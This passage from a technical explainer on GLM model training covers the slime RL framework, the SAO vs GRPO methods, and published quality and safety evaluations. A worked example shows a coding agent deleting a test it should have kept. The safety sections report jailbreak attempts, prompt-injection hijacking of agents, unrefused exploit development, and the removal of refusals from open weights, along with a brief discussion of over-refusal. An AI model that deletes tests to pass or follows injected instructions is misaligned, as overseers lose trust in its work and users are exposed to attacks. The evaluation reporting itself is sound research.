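- The model drafts several tokens ahead and checks them in one pass. On Zhipu's private prompts, it accepted an average of 2.76 tokens per pass.
- Some GPUs only read prompts and others only write responses, so a long prompt doesn't interrupt responses already in progress.
- All the turns of one conversation go to the same group of GPUs, which keep their calculations for the earlier turns.

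The last measure can save a lot of computation. If a conversation has 20 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens, rereading the whole history at every turn means processing 210,000 tokens. Saving the earlier calculations reduces this to 20,000.

Large training runs also need to keep running when a server fails. Each SGLang server regularly sends a signal that it is working. If a server becomes unhealthy, slime shuts it down and sends its requests to other servers. The team doesn't report how much time any of these measures saved.

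When a few rollouts are very long, generation typically takes more than 90% of reinforcement-learning time, according to *slime*. APRIL, a separate project that works with slime, shortens the wait in another way. It starts more rollouts than a batch needs, stops generating when enough have finished, and keeps the unfinished ones for later. For example, if a batch needs four rollouts, APRIL might start six and train on the first four to finish.

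If slime threw away the unfinished rollouts, the training data would contain too many short responses and too few of the problems that need long ones. However, a rollout that resumes after an update contains text from two versions of the model, so APRIL causes some of the problems of asynchronous training even on shared GPUs.

### GLM-5.2's move away from GRPO

GRPO adds another delay to asynchronous training because it can't score a response until the rest of that response's group has finished. If seven responses take a minute and the eighth takes an hour, the first seven are almost an hour out of date when training begins.

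For GLM-5.2, Zhipu replaced GRPO with PPO, the older method that uses a value model, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Another reason the article gives for the change is that some attempts were so long that the team had to divide them, which made it hard to average over a group. Baseten describes how attempts are divided in GLM-5.3's training. When an attempt no longer fits in the model's context window, the software summarizes the history and the model continues from the summary.

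Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) give the closest first-hand account in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. The two lead researchers did the work as interns at Zhipu. Their method, SAO, is a variant of PPO that generates one rollout per prompt, and they state that Zhipu used it in GLM-5.2's agent training. This supports the reported change for agent tasks but doesn't show that Zhipu also dropped GRPO for General RL.

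With one rollout, there is no group average, so SAO relies on its value model to predict the final reward from any point in the rollout. The change in this prediction from one token to the next is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the predicted reward before token $t$, $r_t$ is any reward received at that token, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which is 1 in the example below. The advantage also includes later changes, with weights that shrink with distance:

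$$A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda A_{t+1}.$$

Suppose a coding agent finds the right file, deletes a test it should have kept, then submits its work and receives a reward of 0. To keep the numbers simple, each action in the table is a single step and $\lambda$ is 0.8.

| Action | Predicted reward before | Change | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right file | 0.4 | +0.2 | −0.26 |
| Delete the test | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.58 |
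| Submit | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.10 |

GRPO would give all three actions the same advantage. Here the deletion gets most of the blame, although finding the right file still gets some. SAO skips text from tools when calculating these changes, because the model didn't write it.

Hou and colleagues tested SAO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that solves mathematics problems using Python. "Masked" means that training ignores tokens whose probabilities have changed too much, as in GLM-5.

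| Training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 |
| Standard GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| Masked GRPO | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

Masking accounts for most of the gain over standard GRPO, which collapsed after about 160 steps. GLM-5's agent training already used masking, so the fairer comparison for GLM-5.2 is between the last two rows, where SAO leads by about four points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, SAO scored 29.8% against 27.0% for masked GRPO. That test has 500 tasks, so the difference could be due to chance.

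SAO depends heavily on the value model. When the researchers replaced it with a baseline that averaged recent rewards, the AIME 2025 score was 79.8, slightly lower than before reinforcement learning. They also found it essential to train the value model on a large amount of data beforehand.

Zhipu hasn't released that value model or the process for making it, according to *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at the Chinese retailer JD.com, used slime to reproduce SAO without the advance training, on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The table gives their version's lead over GRPO in percentage points, averaged over three years of the AIME mathematics competition.

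| Task | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in a single response | −9.9 | −1.7 |
| Mathematics with a Python tool | −6.0 | +1.4 |

The untrained value model explains much of the slow start. Bai and colleagues improved on this by training with groups first and switching to single rollouts once the value model was accurate enough. But even after the original version caught up, it was better only on the task with a tool. A short response contains few separate decisions for the value model to evaluate, so a group average works well.

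These results suggest that GRPO remains a sensible choice for General RL. Hou and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to human-feedback training without agents. They did test SAO on a writing task where an AI judge first rewarded a cute style and later a classical one. The policy adapted quickly each time the preferred style changed, but they compared SAO with an average-reward baseline rather than GRPO.

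### GLM-5.3's reported speed gain

Zhipu reports that changes to slime more than doubled training speed for GLM-5.3. SemiAnalysis reports a gain of over 2.3 times in end-to-end throughput, and CometAPI says this applies to long coding tasks. Both cite or summarize Zhipu's announcement. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), doesn't include the figure.

Neither account gives the baseline or the hardware. A gain on long coding tasks is also weak evidence of a similar gain in General RL, where responses are shorter and there is less waiting time to eliminate.

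Baseten describes two of the changes. slime and its router now schedule requests together, so a GPU gets new work as soon as it has room. Distillation from several teachers also needs fewer GPUs, because slime keeps only the active teacher on them and loads the next one in the background. Ten teachers the size of GLM-5.3, at 744 billion parameters each, would take about 7.4 TB even in FP8, so keeping them all on GPUs would be expensive.

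Faster software allows more training in the same time, but Zhipu also built new training tasks for GLM-5.3. The model's higher benchmark scores therefore don't measure the effect of the software.

### Systems built on slime

Other organizations have adapted slime. Miles, from the company RadixArk, adds tools for large commercial training runs and a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by updating only a small set of added weights. The vLLM project maintains vime, which replaces SGLang with vLLM, a competing program for generating text. vLLM's *Customization Guide* lists the same settings for custom rewards and filters as slime, so a reward written for slime should need little change to work in vime.

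slime's developers deliberately support only SGLang, because a program that works with several generators may not be able to use the best features of each. The existence of vime shows that the rest of slime doesn't depend on that choice.

The extension most relevant to General RL is qqr, which ranks responses to open-ended requests in a tournament instead of scoring each one separately. This could help when a judge gives several good responses nearly the same score.

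The README calls slime "one of the most battle-tested" frameworks of its kind. Its use for six GLM models is good evidence that it works at large scale, but not that it is faster than the alternatives. Neither the README nor the LMSYS post compares it on speed with competitors such as veRL and OpenRLHF. LMSYS claims that SGLang runs as fast inside slime as it does alone, but gives no measurements.

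### What outsiders can reproduce

slime is free to use and modify under the Apache 2.0 license, according to ThakiCloud. Zhipu has also released the weights of GLM-4.5 and its successors up to at least GLM-5.3. The data and reward models for General RL are a different matter. The *GLM-4.5* report announces the release of weights, code and a benchmark toolkit, but none of the other items in this table.

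| Part of General RL | Announced as public in *GLM-4.5* |
|---|---|
| Training software | Yes |
| Finished model | Yes |
| Code for running the benchmarks | Yes |
| Training prompts and annotated function calls | No |
| Rubrics and human preference data | No |
| Reward models and critique model | No |

Outsiders can therefore check some of the finished model's benchmark scores but can't repeat the training that produced them. Training the released chat model further wouldn't show what General RL contributed, because that model has already gone through that stage.

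Hardware is another obstacle. Training with the common Adam optimizer typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. For GLM-4.5, that is 5.7 TB, enough to fill 71 GPUs with 80 GB each, before counting the memory for the text in progress. GLM-4.5-Air would need at least 22 GPUs.

Testing the ideas behind General RL is much more practical on a smaller model. A university group could install slime, download an open model with a few billion parameters, and combine public constraint checks with a public reward model. The group could then remove one checker at a time to test whether the combination reduces reward hacking. Zhipu's team never published that comparison. slime can also save rollouts and repeat the training step on them, which makes errors easier to trace.

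Bai and colleagues at JD.com had slime and a published description of SAO, and wrote their own code for updating weights in the middle of a rollout. They could test the method and find a weakness in it, but without Zhipu's value model they couldn't check whether the original version performs as well as reported.

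## What the published evaluations show about response quality and safety

Outsiders can't repeat General RL, but they can test the resulting model. Most published evidence on GLM-4.5's general behavior comes from Zhipu's own tests, and most of the independent tests cover later models.

### Zhipu's test with 660 prompts

Zhipu's team collected 660 real user prompts in seven categories, including mathematics, code and text generation. For each prompt, one evaluator scored responses from GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 on a scale of 0 to 10. The responses appeared in random order, without the models' reasoning. The same person scored a whole batch so that differences between evaluators would not affect the comparison.

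*GLM-4.5* gives average scores without error ranges. The usual 95% margin of error for a lead is

$$1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts and $s$ is how much the lead typically varies from prompt to prompt. The team doesn't publish $s$, so the last column assumes 2 points. The bottom row weights each language by its number of prompts.

| Prompts | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Lead over DeepSeek | Margin of error |
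|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (392) | 8.66 | 8.62 | 8.13 | 0.04 | ±0.20 |
| Chinese (108) | 8.37 | 8.05 | 7.03 | 0.32 | ±0.38 |
| Other languages (160) | 8.49 | 8.27 | 6.63 | 0.22 | ±0.31 |
| All (660) | 8.57 | 8.44 | 7.59 | 0.13 | ±0.15 |

The English lead of 0.04 over DeepSeek is effectively a tie, since reliably detecting a gap that small would take almost 20,000 prompts. The overall lead of 0.13 is borderline, and would just exceed the margin if $s$ were 1.5. The leads over Kimi K2 are much too large to be chance, but Kimi K2 produced no separate reasoning, so the team had none to hide. Among the English prompts, it fell furthest behind GLM-4.5 on logic problems (7.07 against 9.25), probably partly because it lacked time to reason. In Chinese and the other languages, its largest deficit was on objective questions.

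GLM-4.5's most consistent strength is text generation, where it beat DeepSeek by 0.78 points in English, 0.41 in Chinese and 1.04 in other languages. Holistic RL targets this kind of open-ended work. The team also lists objective questions among the model's strengths in English, but GLM-4.5 scored 8.82 on them, the lowest of the three models.

The margins of error cover only the choice of prompts. Adding prompts wouldn't correct for an evaluator who likes GLM-4.5's style, and the team doesn't report how often a second person agreed with the scores or whether it hid the models' names. Zhipu also chose the prompts, the evaluator and the competitors, and it included no closed models such as GPT-4.1. Holistic RL's training prompts have seven primary categories, as the test does. If the categories are the same, GLM-4.5 was trained on the test's mix of tasks.

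In a smaller test, the team picked 100 texts that current tools commonly mistranslate, and human judges scored translations from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote them. GLM-4.5 averaged 1.71 and the best specialized translation model 0.65. This selection put the specialized models at a disadvantage, so the gap partly reflects the choice of texts.

For *GLM-5*, annotators scored anonymized responses to 141 multilingual dialogue prompts, and GLM-5 scored higher than GLM-4.7. Hiding the models' names is an improvement. But some of the prompts came from failures that users had reported. If those were failures of GLM-4.7 or its predecessors, the comparison is biased toward GLM-5, much as choosing prompts because they trigger faults exaggerates the initial fault rate.

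### What users prefer

LMArena avoids some of these problems by letting the public vote between pairs of responses. Zhipu researcher Yuxuan Zhang reported in *Z.ai GLM-4.6* (2025) that GLM-4.6, the next model after GLM-4.5, had tied for first place with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but didn't specify the category or what counted as a tie. The result is still better evidence of broad appeal than the 660-prompt test, because Zhipu chose neither the prompts nor the voters.

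Zhipu also released GLM-5 anonymously on the model marketplace OpenRouter, under the name Pony Alpha. About 25% of users guessed that it was a new Claude model, and 20% guessed DeepSeek. The team takes the enthusiastic response as proof of quality, but published users' guesses rather than ratings against other models.

Voters pick the answers they like, which can include flattering or confidently wrong ones, so a high rank doesn't show that a model is accurate or safe.

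### Factual errors and sycophancy

GLM-4.5 answered 26.4% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. That is close to DeepSeek-R1-0528 (27.8%) but far below Gemini 2.5 Pro (54.0%). GLM-4.5-Air scored 14.5%.

These figures don't measure how often the models made something up. SimpleQA sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, but the team reports only the correct share. A model that answers 26% of questions correctly might get the other 74% wrong, or it might get 20% wrong and decline to answer the other 54%. Human annotators would probably prefer the model that declines, so the missing numbers are the ones General RL is most likely to change.

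GLM-4.5's base model scored 30.0% on SimpleQA, slightly higher than the finished model. Kimi K2 shows a similar drop, from 35.3% to 31.0%. These drops may not be real, because the scoring methods differ (exact match for the base models, correct answers for the finished ones). But the scores give no sign that post-training as a whole improved factual recall.

Neither *GLM-4.5* nor *GLM-5* includes a test for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, such as agreeing with a false claim. This is a serious gap because training on human preferences can encourage sycophancy. GLM-5's objective of "emotional intelligence" might add to the risk if the reward model rewards agreement as if it were empathy.

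The closest independent evidence is EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* for GLM-5, from the first quarter of 2026. The Zurich-based organization gave the model these scores out of 100:

| Area | Score |
|---|---|
| Resistance to sociopolitical harm, such as propaganda | 96 |
| Opposition to authoritarianism | 82 |
| Human rights | 73 |
| Resistance to historical revisionism | 0 |

The overall rating of 63 matches the unweighted average of the four area scores. The last area tests whether a model sticks to documented facts when a prompt frames a contested event misleadingly, which overlaps with sycophancy. A score of exactly 0 is suspicious because GLM-5 is unlikely to get every historical fact wrong. The score may come from a strict pass mark.

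### SafetyBench

Zhipu's main published safety result for GLM-4.5 is its score on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. The table shows the overall average and the two areas where GLM-4.5 scored lowest.

| Model | Average | Offensiveness | Unfairness and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5 | 84.3 | 78.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 90.5 | 90.3 | 71.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 89.9 | 83.0 | 77.4 |
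| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 85.3 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 88.8 | 84.7 | 72.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 87.8 | 83.3 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.5 | 77.7 | 73.7 |

Zhipu's team names unfairness and bias as the area that needs work. GLM-4.5 scored 77.4 there, its lowest score, but most of the other models did worse and only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better. GLM-4.5 ranks lower against its competitors on offensiveness, where only DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored worse.

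The team may have used only part of SafetyBench. The full results score seven models in each of the benchmark's seven areas, and 48 of the 49 scores end in .0, .3 or .7. This would happen if each area had 300 questions, each worth a third of a point, for a total of 2,100 questions. The standard error of GLM-4.5's average would then be about 0.6 points, so its differences from Gemini, Kimi K2 and GPT-4.1 could easily be noise.

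SafetyBench also seems to share contributors with GLM-4.5. Its author list includes a J. Tang and an M. Huang, who appear to be GLM-4.5's advisors Jie Tang and Minlie Huang. The benchmark has been public since 2023, so some of its questions could be in the training data of any of these models.

### Choosing a safe answer and refusing a harmful request

A multiple-choice question might ask for the best response to someone who wants to read a former partner's email. A model that picks "decline and suggest talking to them" has shown that it can recognize the safe option in a list, but it may still help a user who asks directly for a way into the account. In that case there are no options to choose from, and the model's training to be helpful makes it less likely to refuse.

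Refusal tests grade what the model writes. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, for example, describes a set of 400 harmful requests and a classifier that judges each reply as safe or unsafe. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so a good evaluation also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts that mixes such requests with unsafe ones.

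Resisting manipulation is harder still, because the user keeps trying after the first refusal or disguises the purpose of the request. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that models with strong scores on standard safety tests did much worse when testers tried to get around their safeguards. The report didn't test a GLM model, but there is no obvious reason why GLM-4.5 would be an exception. GLM-4.5's SafetyBench average is evidence that it can recognize safe behavior, but only weak evidence that it behaves safely.

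### The place of safety in General RL

The *GLM-4.5* report mentions safety once in its account of General RL, as one of the factors annotators weigh when choosing between two responses. It doesn't describe a safety rubric, a set of harmful requests or a penalty for unsafe answers.

Safety therefore affects the policy's training mainly through the annotators' single overall label, and annotators can give detail more weight than risk when they choose that label. There are probably also few relevant prompts. If 2% of Holistic RL's roughly 5,000 prompts raised a safety question, the policy would train on only about 100 such prompts.

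Zhipu probably did safety work for its own chatbot that it left out of a report about reasoning, coding and agents. The supervised examples may include refusals, and the unpublished rubrics may include safety criteria. Public chatbots in China also face official requirements. A national standard translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, sets safety baselines that support the registration and testing of generative AI services.

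*GLM-5* has even less on safety. Safety isn't among the three objectives of its General RL, and its evaluation section has no safety benchmark. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers another family of open-weight models, at least lists the kinds of content its safety policies prohibit, and reports few policy violations and few unjustified refusals. But it gives these results mostly in words, so outsiders can't easily check them either.

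### Independent tests with harmful requests

The direct outside test of GLM-4.5 comes from the security company SPLX, which ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios. Without a system prompt, the model did badly on basic safety checks. It did far better with a system prompt that SPLX's software had strengthened. SPLX sells that software, so it benefits from a bad first result, but the pattern is plausible for a model trained to follow system messages.

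Zhipu's models from April 2025, a few months before GLM-4.5, often gave harmful responses. *SafetyFlow* (2025) found harmful responses to about 30% of prompts for the two GLM-4-0414 models and 38% for the two GLM-Z1 models, compared with 11% for Qwen3-32B. GLM-Z1 is the reasoning version of GLM-4-0414, so reasoning training may have made the models less safe. DeepSeek's reasoning model also scores lower on SafetyBench than its ordinary model. If GLM-4.5's Reasoning RL had the same effect, General RL would have had to reverse it.

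The most thorough test covers GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the model on its own servers and published the results as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In July 2026, it found that:

- GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, even when the testers used publicly known methods of getting around refusals.
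- It refused none of 10 tasks that asked it to develop working exploits for software flaws without stating a malicious purpose.
- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than US models.
- None of 31 public attacks succeeded in hijacking it while it worked as an agent with email, calendars and documents.

GLM-5.2 seems to refuse requests that sound malicious, but to refuse much less often when the same kind of help is requested as a technical task. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported a similar result in August 2026. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI.

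CAISI tested the US models with their developers' extra filters but tested GLM-5.2 without any, as it comes when downloaded, so some of the difference between them may come from the filters rather than from training. CAISI also warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals, however well it was trained to refuse.

In November 2026, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a competing family of open models, compared four models as agents. These are the shares of malicious tasks that each fully refused:

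| Model | Direct requests (194) | Malicious instructions in material the agent reads (40) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 71.6% | 22.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.6% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.8% | 15.0% |
| K2-Horizon | 58.2% | 2.5% |

GLM-5.2 did best in the evaluation by K2-Horizon's developers, who had no reason to favor it, but it beat Kimi K3 by only four tasks on direct requests. It wrongly refused one of 57 harmless tasks, so it didn't get its score by refusing everything.

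The 22.5% looks hard to reconcile with CAISI's finding that public attacks never hijacked the model. The discrepancy may be partly because an agent can ignore a malicious instruction without explicitly refusing it. But *K2-Horizon* also rated 45% of GLM-5.2's responses in this group at a severity of 2 or higher, so its attacks were probably more effective than CAISI's public ones.

Refusing all exploit work would also make a model useless to defenders in some cases. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to fight off an attacker after a commercial model had refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

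Zhipu was more cautious with GLM-5.3. Axios reported on August 14 in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

### Why the scores don't isolate General RL

Every score in this section was measured on a finished model. GLM-4.5 also went through pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, Reasoning RL, Agentic RL and the merging of its experts, any of which could have affected how it writes or what it refuses. Zhipu hasn't published a comparison of the model with and without General RL. The instruction-following curve is the closest available evidence, but it covers only one of the four tasks and has no control run.

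Comparing successive models doesn't help much either. GLM-5 differs from GLM-4.5 in size, data and almost every stage of training. GLM-5.3 is GLM-5.2 with extra training for coding and cybersecurity, during which Zhipu also worked to prevent reward hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A change in GLM-5.3's general behavior could come from any part of that training.

A proper comparison would start several runs from one checkpoint saved just before General RL:

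| Version | Further training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Shows behavior before General RL |
| B | Full General RL | Shows the total effect when compared with A |
| C | The same prompts and number of steps, with random rewards | Shows whether extra training alone changes behavior |
| D to G | General RL without one of its four tasks | Shows what each task contributes when compared with B |

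All versions would then need the same treatment in any later stage. If General RL trained only the chat expert, the team would have to repeat the merge for each version and compare the merged models, because the merge could erase some of the differences. Repeating the main runs with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

Evaluators who don't know which version they are reading should score responses to new prompts. With the spread in scores assumed earlier, about 800 prompts would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 points. Detecting a rise in refusals from 70% to 75% would take more, about 1,250 harmful requests per version if each version got different ones. That is three times as many as HarmBench has. The tests should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, false claims that invite agreement, and factual questions, with wrong answers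 counted separately from admissions of ignorance. Mathematics and coding tests would show whether General RL damaged other skills.

Six training runs of a 355-billion-parameter model (version A needs none) would be expensive, but most of them could use a smaller model, as Zhipu did for its Reasoning RL experiments. For GLM-5, the most important comparison may need no new training. If the team kept its checkpoint from the end of Agentic RL, the stage just before General RL, it could run the same tests on that checkpoint and the one from the end of General RL.
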